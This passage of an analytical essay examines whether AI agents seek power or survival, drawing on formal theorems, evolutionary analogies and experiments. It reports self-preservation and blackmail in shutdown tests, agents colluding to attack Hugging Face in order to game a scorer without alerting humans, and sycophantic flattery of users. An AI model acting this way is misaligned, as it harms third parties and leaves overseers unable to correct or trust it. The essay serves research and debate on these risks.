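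Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses formal methods to reach a compatible conclusion. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little about an agent unless we also know what the agent wants. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

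*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to prove that most goals favour survival. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the best available plan. A reward *n* steps ahead counts for γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in one of nine other states. If we randomly assign ten different rewards to the ten states, shutdown gets the highest one only a tenth of the time. In all other cases, the agent does better by staying on.

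Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward that the best plan yields from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself, which no later choice can affect. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single reward. Being free to choose among the nine other states has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine rewards.

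Turner and colleagues prove that the pattern holds widely. If the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of those open to it in another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give the first state more power than the second as the reverse. Moving to the first state also tends to be the best choice, as long as the agent can't reach the same futures another way. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

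Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results don't show what trained systems will do. An agent acts on the rewards it has, no matter how many other ways of assigning rewards would make it act differently. His example is his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If we added enough other crimes to his options, such as blackmail and murder, nearly every way of reassigning his values among them would favour a crime, but he would be hardly more likely to commit one. The proportion would matter if training picked goals at random, but developers at least try to steer it.

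He also objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If we reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, we admit that the number of states was a poor guide to the agent's choice.

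Other philosophers have tried to work out which choices random desires would favour. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that a rational agent with such desires would lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and keeping its options open, but he finds no bias towards survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which takes instrumental convergence as its starting point, quotes his conclusion that we shouldn't give "better than even odds" to choices that promote survival. An agent that cares about the world may also see as many different futures after its shutdown as it would if it kept running, just as dying parents still care what becomes of their children.

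Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. That is true once the goal is gone, but an agent that expects its developers to retrain it tomorrow still has the goal today, and that goal gives it a reason to prevent the retraining.

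Finally, a machine could find power useful without pursuing it by any means available. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He notes that an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but would not sacrifice humanity for tea. How far a machine would go to gain power therefore depends on what other values it learned in training.

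### Aims that training did not intend

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce aims that nobody chose, just as evolution produced people who use contraception. Researchers have seen this on a small scale in AI. Thorstad describes two agents that did well in training. One learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. The other learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, but destroyed the forest when its surroundings changed.

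The AI researcher Quintin Pope replies in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that evolution is a poor guide to training. He argues that evolution shaped human aims only indirectly, by selecting genes that built brains which find certain things rewarding. Each brain then learned what to want during its own lifetime. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. Training adjusts a neural network's connections directly, so Pope thinks we should compare it with a person's learning rather than with evolution.

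This makes contraception less surprising, because people learned to want what their brains found rewarding. Evolution has also had little time to act on its use, since the contraceptive pill went on sale only in 1960. By contrast, a developer who notices an unwanted aim in a model can start retraining it the same week.

Pope gives good reason to doubt that AI will care as little about its developers' wishes as people care about spreading their genes. But the keys and chests example shows, without relying on the analogy with evolution, that more than one aim can produce good behaviour in training. Developers have to notice a wrong aim before they can correct it. And if learners come to want whatever was rewarding, an AI that developers reward for passing tests may come to want to pass tests, whether or not it has the ability the tests were meant to measure.

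Training might also encourage a system to gain power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that gaining power often produces useful results, which developers then reward. Developers who penalise power-seeking only when they notice it may teach the system to hide it. The paper cites an experiment with text-based games in which the models fine-tuned to get the highest score also did the most to gain power.

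Thorstad thinks such failures are much less likely in language models, which are trained on text about nearly every subject and can interpret what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise the moral problem, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do after days of work on a task it could not complete.

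### Whether AI systems have goals at all

Boudry thinks much of this debate rests on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In his view, an animal's goals are drives that it cannot give up, that stay the same across situations, and that belong to a self it tries to preserve, whereas a digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. He writes that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody prompts it.

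He draws on Eric Drexler, a writer on the future of technology, who observes that developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures, rather than whole systems that face pressure to survive. Drexler adds that a single AI product may use dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. Séb Krier of Google makes a related criticism of *Plan A*, an optimistic scenario by the AI Futures Project. He says it assumes that AI's abilities must come as a unified agent with its own drives.

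The AI Futures Project replied that people in the leading laboratories talk about the motivations of AI systems because it is "useful and predictive", and that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals. Boudry says the second point misses Krier's meaning, because "unitary" refers to how coherent any one system's drives are, not to the number of systems.

The first point is stronger. We can predict that a chess program will move its queen out of danger by supposing that it wants to win, without settling whether it wants anything as we do. That prediction does not show that the program would try to stop someone from unplugging it. To learn that, we would have to see whether the apparent goal carries over to new situations.

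Agents also keep working instead of waiting, because the program around the model runs it repeatedly. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that early chatbots did not pursue goals, that agents now pursue them for about an hour, and that this time doubles roughly every seven months. The trend measures how long the tasks would take a skilled person, not how long an agent works on them, and recent estimates are faster. AISI put the doubling time at about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Boudry may be right that today's systems have only narrow targets, but a narrow target doesn't limit the means an agent may use to reach it, and longer tasks give the agent more opportunity to use means its developer never considered.

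### Models facing shutdown or replacement

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum that "AI agents can acquire the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) compares such accounts to campfire ghost stories. Several experiments from 2025 help assess Harari's claim.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour in tests, describes a test in which Claude played an assistant at an invented company and was told to consider how its actions would affect its long-term goals. It could read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared its values, Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. It did so more often when the replacement had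 different values.

The scenario left Claude little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had more options, it strongly preferred to plead with the company's decision-makers. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies. Many of them used blackmail, but none did when the company's plans agreed with the model's goals and nobody threatened to replace it. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

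The 84% figure is hard to explain by instrumental goals alone. An agent that cared only about its task should accept a more capable successor with the same values, as the bridge-designing agent did. The model may have valued its own continuation, or it may have recognised a familiar plot, with a threatened machine, a guilty secret and a deadline, and continued the story as a human writer might have. The lower rate when it suspected a test doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model might behave better when it believes someone is checking, or might take the invented story less seriously.

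Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, used a plainer test. Models solved a series of maths problems on a computer, and partway through they received a warning that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only seven when Palisade also instructed it to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that o3 was simply putting the maths problems first. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering.

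Palisade later found that some other models interfered even when told not to. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again. That warning shouldn't make the maths problems any more important, so the increased resistance is some evidence of a survival drive. But human writing is full of people who resist death, and models might react to the warning this way because they learned from that writing.

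### The Hugging Face attack

Researchers had designed the situations in all these experiments to provoke resistance. In July 2026, AI agents did real damage in a test that was not about survival. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular security flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

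METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main aim in the attack was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. At first they had seemed to want to steal the answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported the attack that way. METR, which tests AI systems, later sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 agents' records, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

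ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken with the specified flaw. The agents that joined in had mostly received these impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents would have received full marks for submitting the flags.

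METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
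| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture. The agents' written reasoning may also omit some of the causes of their behaviour.

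Many agents in the attack gave up their own chances to help the rest, although a reader of Boudry's essay saw the attack as "functional self-preservation". Some risked crashing their own runs to test an idea, and others set up programs that would send back information about the scorer only after the agents themselves had stopped running. One agent had a large budget left and worried about losing its chance, but others persuaded it to end its run early for an experiment. It reasoned that its prospects were probably close to nothing. Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because the likely benefit didn't justify the risk to its task.

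A survival instinct doesn't explain these choices well. The agents treated their own operation as useful but expendable. Many believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had little to gain by continuing. *The Veto Variable* and similar work might count this as support for instrumental goals, since an agent that values survival only as a means should give it up when that serves its aim better. But the sacrifices often helped other agents' scores, which a goal of passing one's own test wouldn't require.

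About 95% of the agents ran the same unreleased model, so the sacrifices could look like the nepotism that Hendrycks expects between copies, but they did not lead to more copies of anything. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations, which may be enough to explain the sacrifices. The agents also wrote about "peers" and "the collective" much as people write about colleagues, so they may have drawn partly on human examples.

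The attack also weakens Drexler's reassurance about short-lived systems. The agent that started the main message board had little budget left when another agent with the same task arrived, so it passed its notes on to the newcomer. The second agent then directed hundreds of others. No single entity was behind the goal, but it outlasted any one agent's time in charge because the next agent could read what the last had written.

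Moral understanding did not offer the protection Thorstad hoped for either. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few held back, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would have deceived a real person. But most carried on. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

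### Survival, scores or human examples

A reader's comment on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggests that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This is the best explanation of the attack as a whole, although training in cooperation probably helped the attack grow. It also fits o3's behaviour in the maths test, which stopped when researchers made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing. It fits the blackmail experiments less well, because the model resisted a successor that would have done the same job better. The model may have been following a story it had learned, or it may have had a real preference for survival, and we cannot tell which from the experiments. Harari's claim therefore goes beyond the evidence.

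Pursuing an assigned score was enough to bring agents into conflict with people. On 4 July, days before the attack, agents used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it failed. Other users needed the same service, so this was competition in the ecological sense. It didn't last, because people still controlled the computers. OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy two days later, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still attacking it.

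## Relations other than competition: parasites, partners, mergers and heirs

The agents that overloaded OpenAI's service were competing with its other users, but evolution has produced other relations between species, and some of them fit people and machines better. Ecologists classify a relation by whether each party is better or worse off than it would be without the other. In competition both are worse off, in parasitism one gains at the other's expense, and in mutualism both gain. Most biologists use "symbiosis" for any close and lasting association between species, so the term also covers a tapeworm and its host.

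Biologists usually measure gain and loss in offspring, but when one of the parties is human we also have to consider welfare. The two measures can give different answers. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today because people breed them, so chickens have done very well by a count of offspring, but few people would want to live as one. A lonely man who enjoys a chatbot's company so much that he stops looking for a partner may be happier and leave no children. For the machine, we can count its copies and measure how long they keep running.

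### Simple parasites and clever hosts

A parasite doesn't have to be cleverer than its host. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the eggs of its reed warbler hosts out of the nest, then calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood. The warblers bring enough food for a brood, and keep feeding the chick when it is several times their size. They bring more food when they hear more begging, a rule that works in nearly every other nest.

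The rabies virus has no brain, and its genome encodes only five proteins, according to *Comparison of intra- and inter-host genetic diversity in rabies virus*. Yet dogs with rabies often become aggressive and bite, and their saliva carries the virus into the next animal. Inside Science reports that a rabid animal's brain shows surprisingly little damage, which suggests the virus acts on systems the brain already has. *Rabies virus modifies host behaviour through a snake-toxin like region* links the change in behaviour to part of a viral protein that resembles a snake toxin and inhibits receptors in the brain.

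Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use rabies to argue that AI could manipulate people without matching their intelligence. According to The Brighter Side of News, they think language models can already exploit people's desire for affection and attention. *Exploiting hosts and vectors* warns that manipulation is hard to tell apart from the general effects of illness, so the rabies example is somewhat uncertain. A virus that disturbs the brain might make an animal bite even if selection had never favoured biting. Likewise, an AI's behaviour may influence people without having spread because of that influence.

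They also ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar. Boudry answers, much as he and Friederich did about the spaniel's ears, that people bred what they liked. He is right that the beet has no intentions, but we can still ask who gains. The beet has gained, since it now covers millions of hectares. A hungry labourer in 1850 also gained from its sugar, while a diabetic today may be harmed by it, so the same plant can be a partner to one person and closer to a parasite on another.

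### The chatbot that flattered its users

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophancy exploits quirks in the people who judge a model's answers. A cuckoo's call exploits warblers in much the same way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a conspicuously sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

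One cause was training on users' thumbs-up ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given users' immediate approval too much weight. Users give these ratings soon after reading, when praise is still pleasant and bad advice has not yet had consequences. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it, and released it although some of its own testers thought the tone was slightly off. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI later promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

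GPT-4o itself, without the update, was hard to retire. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests. By the company's count, only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

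Some people see this as a model surviving by making itself loved. It would count as natural selection only if a heritable trait had helped some versions spread or last. The training behind the April update doesn't qualify, because it adjusted one model instead of selecting from a population. The versions of GPT-4o are a better candidate. The model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025), and each version kept most of the one before. The April version flattered people more than its predecessor did, and OpenAI withdrew it for that reason. So selection did act on a heritable trait here, but against sycophancy.

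The August protest instead kept GPT-4o in use for another six months, and staying in use is part of a model's fitness. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, so a trait that users had missed passed to the successor. This is selection through users, though it is only one case and a company made every decision. As with the cuckoo's eggs, it didn't require the model to want to survive. We don't know that the trait was flattery, since people can miss a familiar voice for many reasons and a model can be warm without agreeing with everything.

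It is also unclear whether GPT-4o was a parasite. The model lasted longer because of its users. Some of them valued its company and advice, but it encouraged delusions in others. To find out whether users were worse off overall, someone would have to compare them with similar people who never used it.

### Whether parasites spare their hosts

If feral AI did live at people's expense, Boudry thinks it would stop short of destroying them. In Boudry's words, "parasites almost never kill off their host populations", and viruses often become less lethal over time. The usual explanation is a trade-off between virulence, meaning the harm a parasite does to its host, and transmission. A parasite that exploits its host harder can infect more new hosts each day, but its host dies sooner. When hosts are plentiful, each infection causes on average

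*R* = *β*/(*m* + *α*)

new ones. Here *β* is the number of new hosts it infects per day, *α* is the daily rate at which the parasite kills its host, and *m* is the rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery. Suppose *m* is 0.04 and three strains are circulating:

| Strain | *β* | *α* | Average length of infection | *R* | Hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 days | 2 | 20% |
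| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.06 | 10 days | 3 | 60% |
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.21 | 4 days | 2 | 84% |

The moderate strain produces the most new infections per host, so over the long run it does better than the severe one. But it still kills 60% of the hosts it infects. The trade-off favours restraint only where more harm would reduce the parasite's own spread.

Something like this happened to Australia's rabbits after 1950, when the authorities released the myxoma virus. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the most common strains killed 70% to 95%, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. The rabbits survived as a species, which supports Boudry, but a species can survive heavy losses, as humans did when the Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe.

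The trade-off no longer holds when a parasite can persist without the host it harms. Rabies kills around 59,000 people a year, but people almost never pass it on, so selection does not favor strains that spare them. *The role of viral evolution in rabies host shifts and emergence* (Mollentze, Biek and Streicker, 2014) explains that the virus can infect a wide range of mammals, but its sustained transmission occurs within particular species. A fungus that attacks amphibians persists on species that tolerate it while it wipes out others, and biologists have linked it to the presumed extinction of about 90 species.

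A chatbot company funded by subscriptions needs its customers to remain able to pay, so it has some reason not to ruin them, but that reason doesn't extend to people who aren't its customers. A feral AI would depend on chips and electricity, and on people only as long as they kept these running. If other machines could do the maintenance, people's deaths would make no difference to the AI, just as the death of a person with rabies makes no difference to the virus.

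An AI running on stolen computers would be a parasite on their owners. Müller and colleagues cite an experiment in which models copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Here the trade-off might work in people's favour, because a program that used all of a computer's processing power would soon attract attention, while one that used 2% might run for years. Criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines already limit how much power they take for this reason. Each owner would then lose little, though the parasite might occupy many computers.

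### What keeps partners honest

Mutualism also needs an explanation, because a partner that takes the benefits without giving anything in return will often leave more offspring. Biologists have found two main safeguards. One is that a partner's reproduction can depend on the other's. Aphids carry bacteria that make nutrients missing from their diet of sap, and mothers pass these bacteria directly to their young, so a bacterium that harms its aphid reduces its own chances of leaving descendants.

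The other safeguard is to punish cheats. Soybean roots have lumps called nodules, where bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In 2003 the biologist Toby Kiers and her colleagues replaced the air around some nodules with a gas mixture containing almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria there had almost none to convert. The plants let less oxygen into those nodules, and the bacteria in them left about half as many offspring as bacteria that were supplying nitrogen.

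People and AI don't share a reproductive fate. A company can copy a model whether or not its users have children, and people can have children without using AI. The nearest equivalent is commercial, since a company whose customers all went bankrupt would soon stop running its models.

People can sanction AI systems, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update within days. But the soybean has advantages that people may lack. It responds to the nitrogen it receives, which is hard to fake, whereas chatbot users often judge advice before they know whether it was any good. Lo and Zhao's calculations of how accurately people must reward helpful systems apply here too. Punishing AI also hurts people more as they come to depend on it. A soybean in well-fertilised soil can manage without its bacteria, but a hospital whose staff have forgotten how to plan shifts by hand can't easily switch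 off its scheduling system, even after a serious fault.

Partners' interests can also change. On some plants, root fungi that help in poor soil become a net burden when a farmer adds fertiliser, because the plant no longer needs what they supply. AI systems currently need people to build and repair their computers, so people have something to trade. As with any reciprocity, this lasts only while nobody else offers the same thing for less.

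Boudry's co-author Simon Friederich has nevertheless proposed a kind of partnership as the goal. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, Friederich (2023) argues that highly capable AI would be dangerous even if it were intent-aligned, meaning that it always tried to do what its operators wanted. It would give them enormous power, which somebody would almost certainly exploit catastrophically in the end. He suggests that liberal democracies, if they allow highly capable AI at all, might let it develop as a social project spanning generations, so that it coexisted with people without simply obeying its operators.

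Friederich's worry about operators is reasonable. If a president ordered an intent-aligned AI to rig an election, it would try to do so, while a symbiotic one might refuse. But the same independence could lead the symbiotic AI to refuse a legitimate order to shut down. Citizens would need to know that its judgement was sound, and if it wasn't, they would have given up the simplest way to correct it. Living together does not by itself make two species good for each other, so the proposal also needs institutions that serve the same purpose as inheritance in the aphid or sanctions in the soybean. For instance, several bodies could each control some of the AI's computers and be able to withdraw them. Friederich later wrote that AI development might have to slow radically for the transition to turn out well.

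### Merging into one individual

Some partnerships have gone further and become a single organism. The cells of animals and plants descend from a union between two microbes, which now reproduce together. Biologists call such an event a transition in individuality. The transition is fraternal if the partners are related, as when single cells joined to form bodies, and egalitarian if they are unrelated, as the two microbes were. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, however, use the related phrase "major transition" for an outcome in which AI would replace or dominate people.

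Natural selection can act on a partnership as a whole only if partnerships themselves meet Lewontin's conditions. This seems puzzling, because the partners would have to reproduce jointly before selection could favour joint reproduction. Rainey proposes that outside conditions can at first make the partners reproduce jointly, which he calls scaffolding.

He illustrates it with two strains of bacteria that differ only in whether they glow red or green. Experimenters put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and started two new communities from each, using about 100 cells per community. When they chose the wells at random, the green strain took over everywhere within 35 rounds because it grew faster. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived. Selection on whole communities overcame the green cells' advantage, although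 neither strain had any way to cooperate. In Rainey's mathematical models, such communities evolve interactions that keep the mixture balanced even after the experimenters stop choosing.

A law could provide a similar scaffold for people. Suppose it required everyone to carry an AI device, and every child to receive a device loaded with the contents of a parent's. If one family's AI helped its members stay healthy and find partners, they would have more children, who would inherit the same AI along with their genes. Selection would then act on the person and the AI together, and Rainey expects people to become increasingly dependent on their devices as a result. He calls such transitions "imminently realizable".

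That is true of the law, which a parliament could pass next year, but much less true of the merger. Human generations are so long that even a very helpful family AI would take many centuries to spread through a population this way. The inherited part of the AI would also have to survive perhaps 25 years of updates in each generation. If a software company could change every family's AI overnight, little inherited variation would remain for selection to act on. Rainey also worries that a government or religious group able to edit what parents' devices passed on could bias the next generation's behaviour without waiting for any evolution.

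Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) extends the argument. A transition is autogenic if the new component comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from people. The paper, published in *Comptes Rendus Biologies*, considers three routes:

| Form of AI | What the route requires | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting systems that don't replicate | People's number of children comes to depend on how well they fit in with these systems | The freedom to live apart from AI without leaving fewer descendants |
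| AI lineages that replicate | AI varies and multiplies, people become reliably tied to it, and policing, sanctions or choice of partners contains the conflicts | Independence, as each side comes to rely on the other |
| AI inherited within families | A stable rule gives children AI derived from their parents' AI | The ability to grow up and live without AI |

Lasting systems would change which people have the most children, but a person and an AI would not reproduce as a unit, so Rainey doesn't count this as a full transition. He considers AI inherited within families the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

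He also describes a case that could unfold much faster than human generations, in which businesses reproduce. Firms compete but seldom have offspring. If a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge and decisions were all part of a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system into a new branch and hire new people to work with it. The branch would resemble its parent, and the most successful businesses would leave the most branches. Workers would then get and keep their jobs according to how well they complied with the AI. Fast-food chains already reproduce in roughly this way, using manuals, and doing it with AI would require no new law.

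In every known transition of this kind, the parts have lost autonomy. One of the two microbes in the ancient union gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Mitochondria have multiplied even more successfully than chickens, but they can't live outside the cell. Rainey points out that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the partner that began the association, so people could end up in the mitochondria's position.

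The paper sets out conditions for a merger and doesn't predict that one will happen, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) emphasises. Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg also stress that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. A merger would not necessarily produce a shared mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats that as a separate question and asks what more such a composite would need to be a cognitive individual. A business and its staff, for example, could reproduce as a unit while the staff kept their own thoughts and disliked the arrangement.

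### Machines as heirs

Some writers think even replacement need not be a loss. Moravec expected robots to displace people, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit our culture instead of our genes. Parents generally hope their children will outlive and surpass them, and he thought we could feel the same about machines.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has made a similar case in talks since 2023. He argues that humanity has no common authority that could stop AI development, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. In his view, the most intelligent beings will then tend to gain resources and power. He concludes that succession is inevitable and that we should prepare for it and welcome it.

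The step from intelligence to power is less certain than the others, since better competitors do not always displace weaker ones and people may keep control of the things machines need. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it welcome. Sutton can reply that we can choose how to regard our successors, and that it would be narrow-minded to prefer our own kind merely because it is ours.

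But the appeal to parenthood assumes that the heirs would carry on something we care about, which descent alone does not show. The canine venereal tumour, a cancer that spreads between dogs when they mate, descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago, yet nobody would call it a worthy heir. What persists in a lineage depends on what selection or the lineage's makers preserve. For example, the short story that Hintze's self-copying models carried decayed because nothing depended on keeping it.

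Machines that learn from human writing inherit more from us than a tumour inherits from a dog. They can explain a joke or a moral principle, but they may not share the values they explain, just as a historian can explain the values of ancient Sparta without sharing them. Even machines that shared our values might not pass them on if machines without those values spread faster.

Values also change between human generations. Most of us are glad that we don't share all the values of our ancestors in 1500, so we needn't require our heirs to agree with us about everything. But people in 1500 could be confident that their descendants would feel pain and pleasure and care about one another, because children grow up with much the same brains as their parents. We can't be as confident about machines. If our successors weren't conscious, they couldn't benefit from what we left them. Bostrom has described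 a possible future like this, full of technological marvels that benefit nobody because nobody is conscious.

Researchers can't yet reliably tell whether a machine is conscious, and a machine trained on human writing could describe feelings whether or not it had any. Parents can usually see how their children have turned out before they hand over the family business, but people who gave machines control might not find out how the machines had turned out until it was too late to take control back.
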